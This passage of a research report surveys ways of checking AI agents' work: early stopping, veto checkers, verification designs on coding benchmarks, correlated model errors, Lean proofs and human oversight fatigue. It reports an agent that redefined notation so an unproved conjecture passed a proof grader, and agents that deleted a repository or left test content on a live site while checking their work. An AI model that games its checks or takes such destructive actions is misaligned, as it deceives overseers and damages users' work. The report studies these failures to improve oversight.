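An M_t of 10 means the scores so far are ten times as probable in a failing run as in a successful one. The method then records the highest M_t in each successful run among the remaining runs and sets a threshold that few of these peaks exceed. In use, the system stops a run as soon as M_t crosses the threshold. Because the threshold is based on the peak of a whole run, the limit on false alarms holds however many steps the run takes.

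The method also allows for the chance that the past runs were unusually good or bad. Let α be the share of successful runs that it may stop and δ the acceptable risk that the threshold is set too low. With n successful runs, the threshold can be no higher than the highest of their n peaks. The chance that all n peaks lie too low is (1 − α)^n, which must not exceed δ. Sadhuka and colleagues assign 90% of the user's limit to α and 10% to δ. For an overall limit of 5%, the method needs at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold, and with fewer it never stops a run.

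The guarantee covers only false alarms, and it holds only if new runs resemble the old ones. How many failing runs the method catches depends on how informative the checker's scores are. One test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. With the false-alarm limit set at 40%, the method stopped 31% of successful runs and 78% of failing ones. Using the raw scores with the same nominal limit caught 84% of failing runs but also stopped 60% of successful ones.

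Stopping runs early saves computation, but the benefit can be small. On a set of mathematics problems, the method used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the correct answers. The method's best result on any dataset was keeping about 90% of the correct answers with 80% of the tokens.

A checker can also interrupt a run to correct it, but this can make the agent do worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a run would fail. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning that failure was likely. On HotpotQA, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's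 success rate from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7's stayed at 70%.

The explanation is that an interruption can rescue a failing run but can also ruin a good one. If p is the share of runs that fail without interruptions, r the share of those that interruptions rescue, and d the share of successful runs that they ruin, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Interruptions therefore help only if the failure rate p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on simulated household chores, the model Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time. Interruptions rescued about 12% of failing runs (r) and ruined about 56% of successful ones (d), so the break-even failure rate was 82%. These rates imply a gain of 4.5 percentage points in the success rate. With the same r and d, an agent that succeeded half the time would have lost 22 points.

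Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect predictions of failure would have added only four to eight points, because the agents handled mid-task corrections poorly. They recommend measuring r and d on about 50 tasks before turning on such a checker. In their experiment, the checker warned only that failure was likely. A checker that waits for finished work and names a specific error gives the worker more information.

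### Critics with a veto

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system in which any single checker can veto the work. Their company, Isotopes AI, uses it for financial analysis. A planner writes the plan and the acceptance criteria, and the user approves both before work starts. Worker agents then write and run code, but they can't approve their own work. One checker examines the code, another examines any charts, and a third compares the final output with what the user wanted. Workers and checkers use models from different companies.

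Rejected work goes back to the workers, who try again under the same plan. If they keep failing, the problem goes to the user. In one task, the system matched nine invoices against a company's recorded expenses. The code for reading healthcare invoices left out the invoice numbers, which an auditor would need, and took four attempts to pass. No error message would have revealed the omission, because the resulting table had the right columns.

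The company reports results from 522 sessions with customers. The work passed every check at the first attempt in 130 sessions, and in another 344 it passed after the code or chart checker sent it back. The final checker, which formed the second layer, added little. Problems got past the first layer in 48 sessions, and in seven of these the work passed after the final checker sent it back. Users rejected the result in the other 41, or 7.9% of all sessions. In the sessions with retries, the retries took up 38.6% of the credits that customers paid for.

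Vijayaraghavan and colleagues conclude that the checkers cut the error rate from 75% to 7.9%. But the 75% is the share of sessions in which the first attempt did not pass the checkers, and nobody measured how many rejections were correct. An overly strict checker would produce a similar figure. Users may also have accepted results with errors they did not notice.

A direct comparison of a single agent with the full system on the invoice task is more informative, though very small. The single agent got the right answer in 6 of 10 trials and the full system in 18 of 20, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers asked the single agent to verify five of its correct answers, it changed three of them to wrong ones.

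### Seventeen designs compared

Zhang and colleagues compared checks at four points in a coding agent's work. A harness can tell the agent at the start to check its work, remind it during the task, make it check again when it tries to finish, or send the result to a separate checker. They tested 17 designs with seven coding models from five Chinese developers. They used tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. Each model attempted each task three times. Without added checks, the models solved an average of 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks.

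The table shows the average change in percentage points and the total cost as a multiple of the cost without added checks. The ranges cover the different designs of each type.

| Type of check | Designs | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
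| Self-checking at completion | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | up to 1.76 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.56 |
| Separate checker | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

Reminders to check their work helped the models a little, and worked better in the developer's standing instructions than in the user's request. Without reminders, the models followed only 6–14% of their rounds of editing with a recognisable check before they edited again or stopped. With reminders, they also wrote less text overall, so the reminders added almost nothing to the cost of running them.

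The effect of self-checking at completion depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Asking the worker to reread its changes added less than one point on either benchmark. The most effective prompt told every worker that an automated check had found the task incomplete and that it should continue, although the harness had not checked the work. Some workers got this message before finishing, once they had used 80% of their time. This false rejection added about six points on both benchmarks. Some of the benefit of any checker may therefore come from making the worker continue rather than from what the checker finds.

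A separate checker improved results as much or more at a lower cost. It could let good work pass, and when it objected, it gave the worker something specific to fix. The checker model, Qwen3.7-Plus, was also priced at less than a quarter of what the most expensive worker models cost.

### Differences between models

Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. The next table compares the early false rejection with a separate checker that sees the task and the worker's changes. It gives the change in percentage points for each model.

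| Model | False rejection, Terminal-Bench | Checker, Terminal-Bench | False rejection, SWE-bench | Checker, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +8.3 | +19.0 | +2.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +8.0 | +10.7 | +1.1 | +4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +11.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +17.9 | +9.5 | +4.6 | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +1.2 | +3.6 | +9.2 | +3.4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +17.2 |
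| MiniMax-M2.5 | +7.1 | +7.1 | +11.5 | +13.8 |
| Average | +6.0 | +6.9 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

One extra success or failure changes a model's score by a little over one point, so small differences mean little. The large differences don't follow a simple pattern. The checker helped Qwen3.7-Max greatly on Terminal-Bench and not at all on SWE-bench, while the reverse was true for Kimi. A checker that works well for one model and kind of task may not work for another.

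The researchers also tested 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game or an interactive 3D lamp. Raters compared versions made with and without added checks, not knowing which was which. For the four designs with a separate checker, the checked version's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 13 to 24 percentage points. For the other types of check, the difference was between −3 and +3 points. Much of the separate checkers' advantage came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which had leads of 71 to 92 points. The other six models averaged leads of about 4 to 13 points, depending on the design.

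### What the checks found and what they broke

In one of the clearest successes, a checker caught an error in an account-balance program that had been translated from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. The worker, Qwen3.7-Max, had tested its translation with valid and invalid transactions and found that the output matched the original exactly. The checker then tried a transaction that pushed a balance below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which made the record one character too long. The original left the sign out because its balance field had no room for one. After the checker reported this, the worker reproduced the error, corrected it and passed the benchmark's tests. Without a checker, the same model declared success but failed the tests.

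Even when a checker finds an error, the worker may not have time to fix it. In another run, the checker correctly reported that a program did not finish cleaning up after a user cancelled it, but the 45-minute time limit ran out before the worker could repair the program.

Self-checking sometimes damaged the work. In one task, the worker had to set up a server that published a website whenever somebody submitted a change. Qwen3.7-Max, told to test its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This also deleted the publishing script, and the version it rebuilt failed. On the same task, Kimi, asked to recheck its work, submitted test content to the live site and left it there. Both models passed without the added checks. The separate checker was told to leave the work unchanged and experiment elsewhere, which guards against this kind of damage.

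Self-checking at completion lowered the score in 27 of 112 combinations of design, model and benchmark, and a separate checker lowered it in 5 of 56. Many of these drops are small enough to be due to chance, but some are not. Asking DeepSeek V4-Flash to run and check the work lowered its Terminal-Bench score by nearly 11 points.

### More checkers and more rounds

Adding checkers brings diminishing returns. With one of the designs, a single checker raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 56.8% to 62.7%. Three more checkers added another 3.1 points. Four successive rounds with one checker did about as well as four checkers at once, but cost more:

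| Checking | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One checker, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two checkers, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four checkers, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One checker, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One checker, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Checking cost about the same with four checkers as with four rounds, but rounds were more expensive overall because the worker had to resume after each one, whereas it received the four checkers' findings together. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%. Extra rounds can also add false findings. *When Does a Second Model Help?* cites an earlier experiment in which repeated review produced 62% more of them without catching more errors.

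The gains in this study could be smaller or larger on a full benchmark or in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks that make differences between designs easier to see. They picked 31 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks partly by how often four of the models had solved them in a pilot, to get a mix of easy, hard and borderline tasks. They also adjusted the set of SWE-bench tasks after seeing the results without added checks, to include some with room for improvement. All the separate reviews came from Qwen3.7-Plus, so the results do not show how much the choice of checker matters, or whether a checker is less useful to models that resemble it.

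### Starting with a fresh context

Companies that use AI to review code report that separate checkers also find many errors outside benchmarks. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition's Devin Review finds an average of two bugs in each code change written by Devin, the company's coding agent. About 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors or security flaws. The two agents now exchange findings and corrections before a person looks at the change. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it doesn't explain how Cognition confirmed that the bugs were real or give the number of false alarms or missed bugs.

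Cognition found that the review worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand, and Yan offers two reasons. First, a reviewer that has not seen the instructions has to work out what the code does by reading it, so it may question something the worker accepted, such as a user's request for an insecure design. Second, models tend to reason less well as their context grows, and after hours of work a coding agent's context is full of files, commands and abandoned ideas. The reviewer starts with only the changes and looks up whatever else it needs.

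A reviewer that starts with a fresh context can still look beyond the changes it is checking. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI uses a reviewer on all its internal code changes, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. This reviewer did much better with access to the whole codebase than with the changes alone. Both companies' reviewers can therefore consult the surrounding code.

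Independent evidence for the fresh-context explanation is limited. In *Cross-Context Review*, the experiment with 150 planted errors, a review in a fresh session did barely better than a single review in the original session. It did clearly better than a second review in the original session (28.6% to 21.7% on the combined score used earlier), but this mainly suggests that reviewing twice in the same session is a poor idea. The experiment used short programs, tutorials and scripts, so it may understate the benefit after hours of work, when the worker's context is much longer.

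Even the fresh reviewer caught only 27% of the planted errors. It found 48% of the factual mistakes but 19% of the omissions, which fits the earlier point that omissions are harder to check than statements. Reviewers in a new session that also received the original request scored lower, at 23.8%, though the difference could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues found mixed results on how much to show a checker. On Terminal-Bench, checkers given the full record of the worker's reasoning and actions added 8.4 to 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 to 6.9 for those given only the task and the changes. On SWE-bench there was no consistent difference, and on the visual tasks checkers given less information did better. The full record also made the checking itself 29–43% more expensive on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the checker only the task and the changes by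 default.

A reviewer that does not know what the user asked for will sometimes object to a deliberate choice. Cognition lets Devin, which has the user's instructions, decide which findings to act on. Yan considers this filtering essential because without it the two agents can get stuck in a loop, do work nobody requested or override the user's decisions.

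## Can a checker catch mistakes it would make itself?

A checker can be accurate on average and still miss the particular mistakes a worker makes. Suppose both models in the receipts example treat a comma as a thousands separator. A German café receipt shows a lunch that cost €12,50, and the worker enters it as €1,250. The checker reads the image the same way and passes the row. The two models' errors are correlated, meaning they get the same items wrong more often than they would by chance. A checker's value therefore depends on its independence from the worker as well as its accuracy.

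### Effective recall

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, express this in a short formula. Let q be the checker's recall on errors whose cause it does not share, and let ρ be the probability that worker and checker share the cause of an error. The checker then catches this share of all errors:

effective recall = q × (1 − ρ)

If a worker gets 5% of 1,000 receipts wrong, there are 50 errors to catch. The table shows how many remain after the check.

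| Recall q | Dependence ρ | Effective recall | Errors left | Share of all receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 30 | 3% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 20 | 2% |

With ρ at 0.5, the checker cannot catch 25 of the 50 errors. Raising its recall on the other 25 to 100% removes only five of the 30 errors that get through, and running the same checker again can't do better. Halving ρ removes ten. A weaker checker can match a stronger one if it is more independent, as the last two rows show.

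Anchan and Sen assumed this formula rather than measuring it. They treat every error as either fully shared or not shared at all, and they assume that the checker never rejects correct work. If a team measures its checker's recall on its own worker's real mistakes, the result already reflects the dependence between the two, so multiplying by 1 − ρ would count it twice.

### Programs written independently

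Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, most of them will almost never fail on the same input. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

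Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, we would expect only about 126 such tests, given the programs' individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a line if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, and other programmers checked for only one of these. In a first analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so the programmers had not simply picked up the same habits from the same teachers.

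Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead everyone to make mistakes. They also suggest that compilers and ordinary tests remove one-off slips, so the remaining faults are disproportionately shared misconceptions. If so, the same could happen with AI agents, which often test their work before a checker sees it. Knight and Leveson caution that their result covered one application and showed that several versions may help less than the theory predicts, not that they don't help.

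*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the original specification, five agent systems with models from several companies, and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected by chance. In the most common fault, programs needed the smallest circle that contains three points but computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Many programs made this mistake, including programs by agents from different companies and in all three languages.

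Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 of the million tests, while the average trio failed 131. But more than half of the 387 comes from one very poor program that failed 10,469 tests, and two sound programs can outvote it. Voting did not remove the mistakes that programs shared, and the worst trios still failed 419 tests.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

Most other measurements come from exams with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models,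 even after accounting for shared developers.

This matters for checking because when two models make different mistakes, their disagreement at least shows that something is wrong. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Part of the excess agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong.

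Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, called CAPA. It compares how often two models give the same answer with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, by chance they would both be right on 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1%, so chance agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is about 0.42. A score of zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means identical answers. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice.

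Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more alike their answers were beyond chance. When nine models graded written answers without an answer key, they gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%, but on the multiple-choice version Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

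The trend is less clear for code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems and found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. But programs by different models still failed on the same tests far more often than expected by chance, and the overlap was greater on edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

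These experiments mostly used models that are now well behind the best, so the exact figures may have changed. A more recent experiment had a similar result. Kohli (2026), cited in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), found that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two votes.

### Reading a model's activations

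A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, may contain information that its written output leaves out, so a checker that reads them might be more independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families. They recorded each model's yes-or-no verdicts on the same set of true and false claims, and trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the activations whether a claim is true.

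They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that two models both accept. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the statistical correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and correlation adds the rest. With both error rates at 20% and r at 0.3, false agreement is 4% + 4.8% = 8.8%. Lowering r to 0.2 reduces it to 7.2%, while keeping r at 0.3 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.1%. So a more accurate pair can share fewer mistakes than a more diverse one.

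False agreement was 13.3% for written verdicts and 9.1% for probes, after the researchers adjusted the verdicts so that both methods called claims true equally often. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The part of false agreement due to chance overlap fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlated errors barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the verdicts' (0.28 for probes and 0.25 for verdicts). The probes also had an advantage because the researchers trained them on labelled claims and did no such training for the written verdicts.

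When the more accurate of two probes accepted a false claim, the other probe rejected it only about 40% of the time. Error rates averaged around 20%, so if the probes' errors had been independent, the other probe would have rejected roughly three-quarters of those claims.

Pairing models from different families did little to help. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). This was partly because two families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the difference with the second type of probe disappeared.

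### Checking across model families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about mixing model families. They had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, school mathematics and factual questions. The models then judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those of models from other families.

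To compare the pairs, they used verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all the solver's answers that are correct

A checker's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its gain is that precision minus the solver's own accuracy. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a checker accepts 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are correct, or 82%, and the gain is 22 points. If the checker instead accepts 28 of the wrong answers, precision drops to 66% and the gain to 6 points. The gain predicts how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. A checker's accuracy is a poor guide to its gain. If the solver is right 90% of the time, a checker that approves everything is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero.

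For the strongest model families, gains from checking were largest when a model checked another family's work, smaller when it checked another model in its own family, and smallest when it checked its own work. Better solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues also compared the text of the models' solutions and found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own.

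They suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from checking themselves because they already do so while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models' outputs. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 used such phrases in only 1–2% of outputs and gained more from a separate self-check. This makes sense because a model that has just reconsidered its answer has already removed the errors it can recognise, and will probably miss the rest on another pass. However, a phrase like "wait" doesn't prove that a useful check followed, and the four families differ in other ways that might explain the result.

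Checks helped more with Sudoku, logic and mathematics than with factual questions. A wrong digit in a Sudoku breaks a visible rule, but a model that has never learned a fact can't confirm it by reasoning longer.

Lu and colleagues and Gorbett and colleagues measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Lu's checkers judged solutions that a model had written, and they could reason first. Gorbett's models judged claims that none of them had written, and they answered in one word. A bias towards solutions like one's own can distort judgements of solutions but hardly affects judgements of such claims. Lu and colleagues found the weakest results when a model was paired with itself, which Gorbett and colleagues never tested. Lu's averages across families include many pairs in which a strong checker judged a weak solver, so some of the gain may come from the checker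 being stronger. Together, the results suggest that a checker from another family is less biased towards the worker's way of solving a problem, but may accept many of the same false claims.

### Why the same model can still find bugs

Cognition has the model that wrote the code review it in a fresh context, and this finds an average of two bugs per change, although Lu's evidence suggests it should achieve little. Yan argues that a coder and a reviewer running the same model differ more than one person would in the two roles, because an agent acts on its context and has no ego to protect. Any bias the two agents share must come from training, which Yan trusts to be good.

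That trust is hard to reconcile with the measurements of shared errors, but there is a clear reason why Cognition's reviewer finds bugs. Some mistakes are slips that the model would avoid on another attempt, such as forgetting an edge case after hours of work. Others are misconceptions that it would repeat every time. A fresh context can help with slips, which are common in long coding jobs. Lu's models answered self-contained problems in one go, and the strong ones had usually checked for slips already, so the checkers had fewer left to find. Cognition's reviewer can also look up the surrounding code, while Lu's checkers had only the problem and the answer.

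The two sources also report different quantities. Verifier gain depends on the wrong answers a checker accepts, whereas a count of bugs found leaves out the bugs it missed. If the reviewer caught 30% of bugs, it would miss four or five for every two it found. So the same model can be well worth running as a reviewer and still miss most of the errors.

Nobody has shown how much of the dependence a fresh context removes. Anchan and Sen call the idea that it removes some "plausible and not established". They propose testing it by giving the same work and the same checking instructions to a model inside the original context and to one outside it. *Cross-Context Review*, the closest to such a test so far, found no clear difference on short documents and programs.

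### Ways to gain independence

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers work out which failures their designs could share and change the designs to prevent those failures, rather than relying on chance to make the designs different. Builders of AI systems can do the same in several ways, some of which take far more resources than others.

Among the options that help, a fresh context takes the fewest resources. It requires extra model calls and time for the checker to understand the work, and it mainly helps with slips. Rewording the prompt takes even fewer resources but achieves almost nothing. Nogueira and colleagues asked models for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach, and the choice hardly affected which tests the programs failed.

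Using a different model helps more. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if programs failed independently. Real votes among five programs by the same model achieved 24% of that improvement, and votes that mixed models achieved 44%. Using a different model requires a second supplier, whose model may cost more and who will see the data. The second model also has to be good enough. By the effective recall formula, replacing a checker that has q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5 with one that has ρ = 0.2 lowers effective recall if the new checker's q is below 0.5.

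Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee that they fail independently either. On Nogueira's scale, where zero means that programs fail together only as often as chance predicts, the pair of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80 and the pair of Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 2.40, though all four models come from different companies. A team that wants an independent pair has to compare candidates on its own tasks, using items with known answers.

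New evidence can expose mistakes that a second opinion would repeat. With the credit card statement, even a checker that misreads commas would catch the €1,250 lunch. Likewise, the result of running a program doesn't depend on what the model believes. The hard part is getting evidence that is independent of the model's mistakes. If a model writes the tests, it can build its misconception into the expected results. Ron and colleagues could detect the wrong circles only because they had a reference program that computed the right ones. They also needed many tests, because 200 random tests have only an 8% chance of finding a fault that shows up on 419 of a million random inputs. Models' failures overlap most on edge cases, so testing those is a better use of effort than adding more random tests.

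A clearer specification removes another cause of shared mistakes. If the instructions are ambiguous, the worker and every checker that reads them may settle on the same wrong interpretation. In Ron's experiment, the specification did not say which of two ways to measure an angle was meant, and some programs failed because they used the wrong one. Clarifying such points takes someone time before the work starts, and whoever writes the specification rarely sees all of its ambiguities.

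A team can also look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. This method doubles the number of questions and works only for claims that have a clear opposite. With written verdicts, it exposed 30% to 78% of the false agreements, depending on the dataset, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. It can't detect errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent, so finding them requires someone who can look up the truth.

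## Who checks the checkers?

Checkers make mistakes just as workers do, so a checker's verdict needs checking too, and so does the verdict of whoever checks the checker. Adding layers helps less than it might seem, because models often make the same mistakes and each layer adds false alarms. Suppose a worker gets 50 of 1,000 receipts wrong and each layer catches 80% of the errors that reach it. If the layers fail independently, one layer leaves ten errors, two leave two, and three leave fewer than one. Layers that make the same mistakes leave more. Even with independent layers, if each wrongly rejects 5% of correct receipts, three layers reject 14% of them.

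A chain of checkers has to end somewhere. It can end with a person, or with a check that people can confirm without trusting any model, such as a machine-checked proof. Alternatively, the system's owner can measure how often the checker is wrong and accept the errors that remain.

### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem Lean addresses as a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so neither a mathematician nor an AI model can get a false step accepted by explaining it well.

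We still have to trust Lean's kernel, the part that checks the steps. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes the kernel as small and adds that people can export a proof and check it independently. Independent checking matters because the kernel is a program too, and Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof. A second checker written by other people might share such a fault, as the missile programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, but this is much less likely than two language models making the same mistake when they read the same argument.

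A large test of this approach began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones had none, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean.

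This is only weak evidence that machine-checked proofs are safer. All three withdrawals go back to a single error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so the error could easily have fallen among those without code by chance. The better argument is that if a proof depends on a wrong sign, Lean rejects it because the next step does not follow.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

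Lean confirms that the code proves the theorem stated in the code, but not that this is the theorem in the paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, according to a passage from Xena's post that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on Mastodon. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is an impressive corollary from the paper, not the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, only that it went with the paper.

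The gap can also be much harder to see. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the proof's text with its Lean code and found two differences. One estimate needs m + 4 derivatives in the text and m + 5 in the code, and one bound in the code has a term that is missing from the text. The code does prove a theorem, but it is slightly different from the one in the text.

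Such differences can arise because a model usually translates the text into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues gave a model a deliberately incorrect factorisation. The model corrected the error while translating, so Lean accepted the translation even though the original was wrong. Such corrections are a problem when the translation is meant to test the text.

A worker can also exploit the gap. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents worked on mathematical problems in Lean and were told not to cheat. The grader blocked four Lean commands but not local notation, which lets a file's writer redefine symbols. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent called prover-theta used local notation to turn an unproved conjecture into a trivially true statement. The words of the theorem stayed the same, so the grader did not detect the change. A student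 could similarly "prove" that 91 is prime by redefining "prime" to mean "odd". A better grader would replace every symbol with its definition before comparing the original and submitted statements.

When a machine checks a proof, people can skip the proof itself, but somebody still has to read the formal statement and its definitions and make sure that the code adds no unproved assumptions. Xena's post explains which tests to run on Lean code written by AI, and notes that nobody has yet run them systematically for many of OpenAI's theorems.

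People can have a perfect formal statement and still not understand why it is true. Quanta Magazine describes a recent proof that a certain mathematical object exists, contrary to an influential 1996 paper. The mathematician Abouzaid says that a formal proof of a version of the statement has given mathematicians confidence in it. But they have only begun to digest the written proof and work out how the two are connected. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this "basically an appeal to authority" and would not claim to know that a theorem is true before studying the proof. By that standard, few people know much of the mathematics they use. The objection is fair if the aim is to understand the theorem, but a system that only has to decide whether to accept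 a piece of work does not need to understand it.

The larger limitation is that most work has no formal statement to prove. No proof can show that a row in the expense report matches its receipt, because that depends on what is in the photograph of the receipt, which a person or program has to check.

### People as the last check

When no proof is available, designers usually end the chain with a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. A user who has to authorise an agent's actions may get so many requests that they start approving them without paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. To judge each request properly, the user would have to keep track of the agent's plan, its tools and everything it has done so far, and the agent adds to this record faster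 than anyone can read it. People also tend to accept automated suggestions, even wrong ones, and are more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own.

Over time, people can also lose the skill itself. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases where the system needs help. Mitchell and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence that the same is happening with AI:

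- An observational study at several medical centres found signs that endoscopists became less skilled after they had worked with AI during colonoscopies.
- Experienced developers who oversaw coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
- Readers took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that a chatbot's answer was accurate.
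- People who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, according to early results from EEG recordings.

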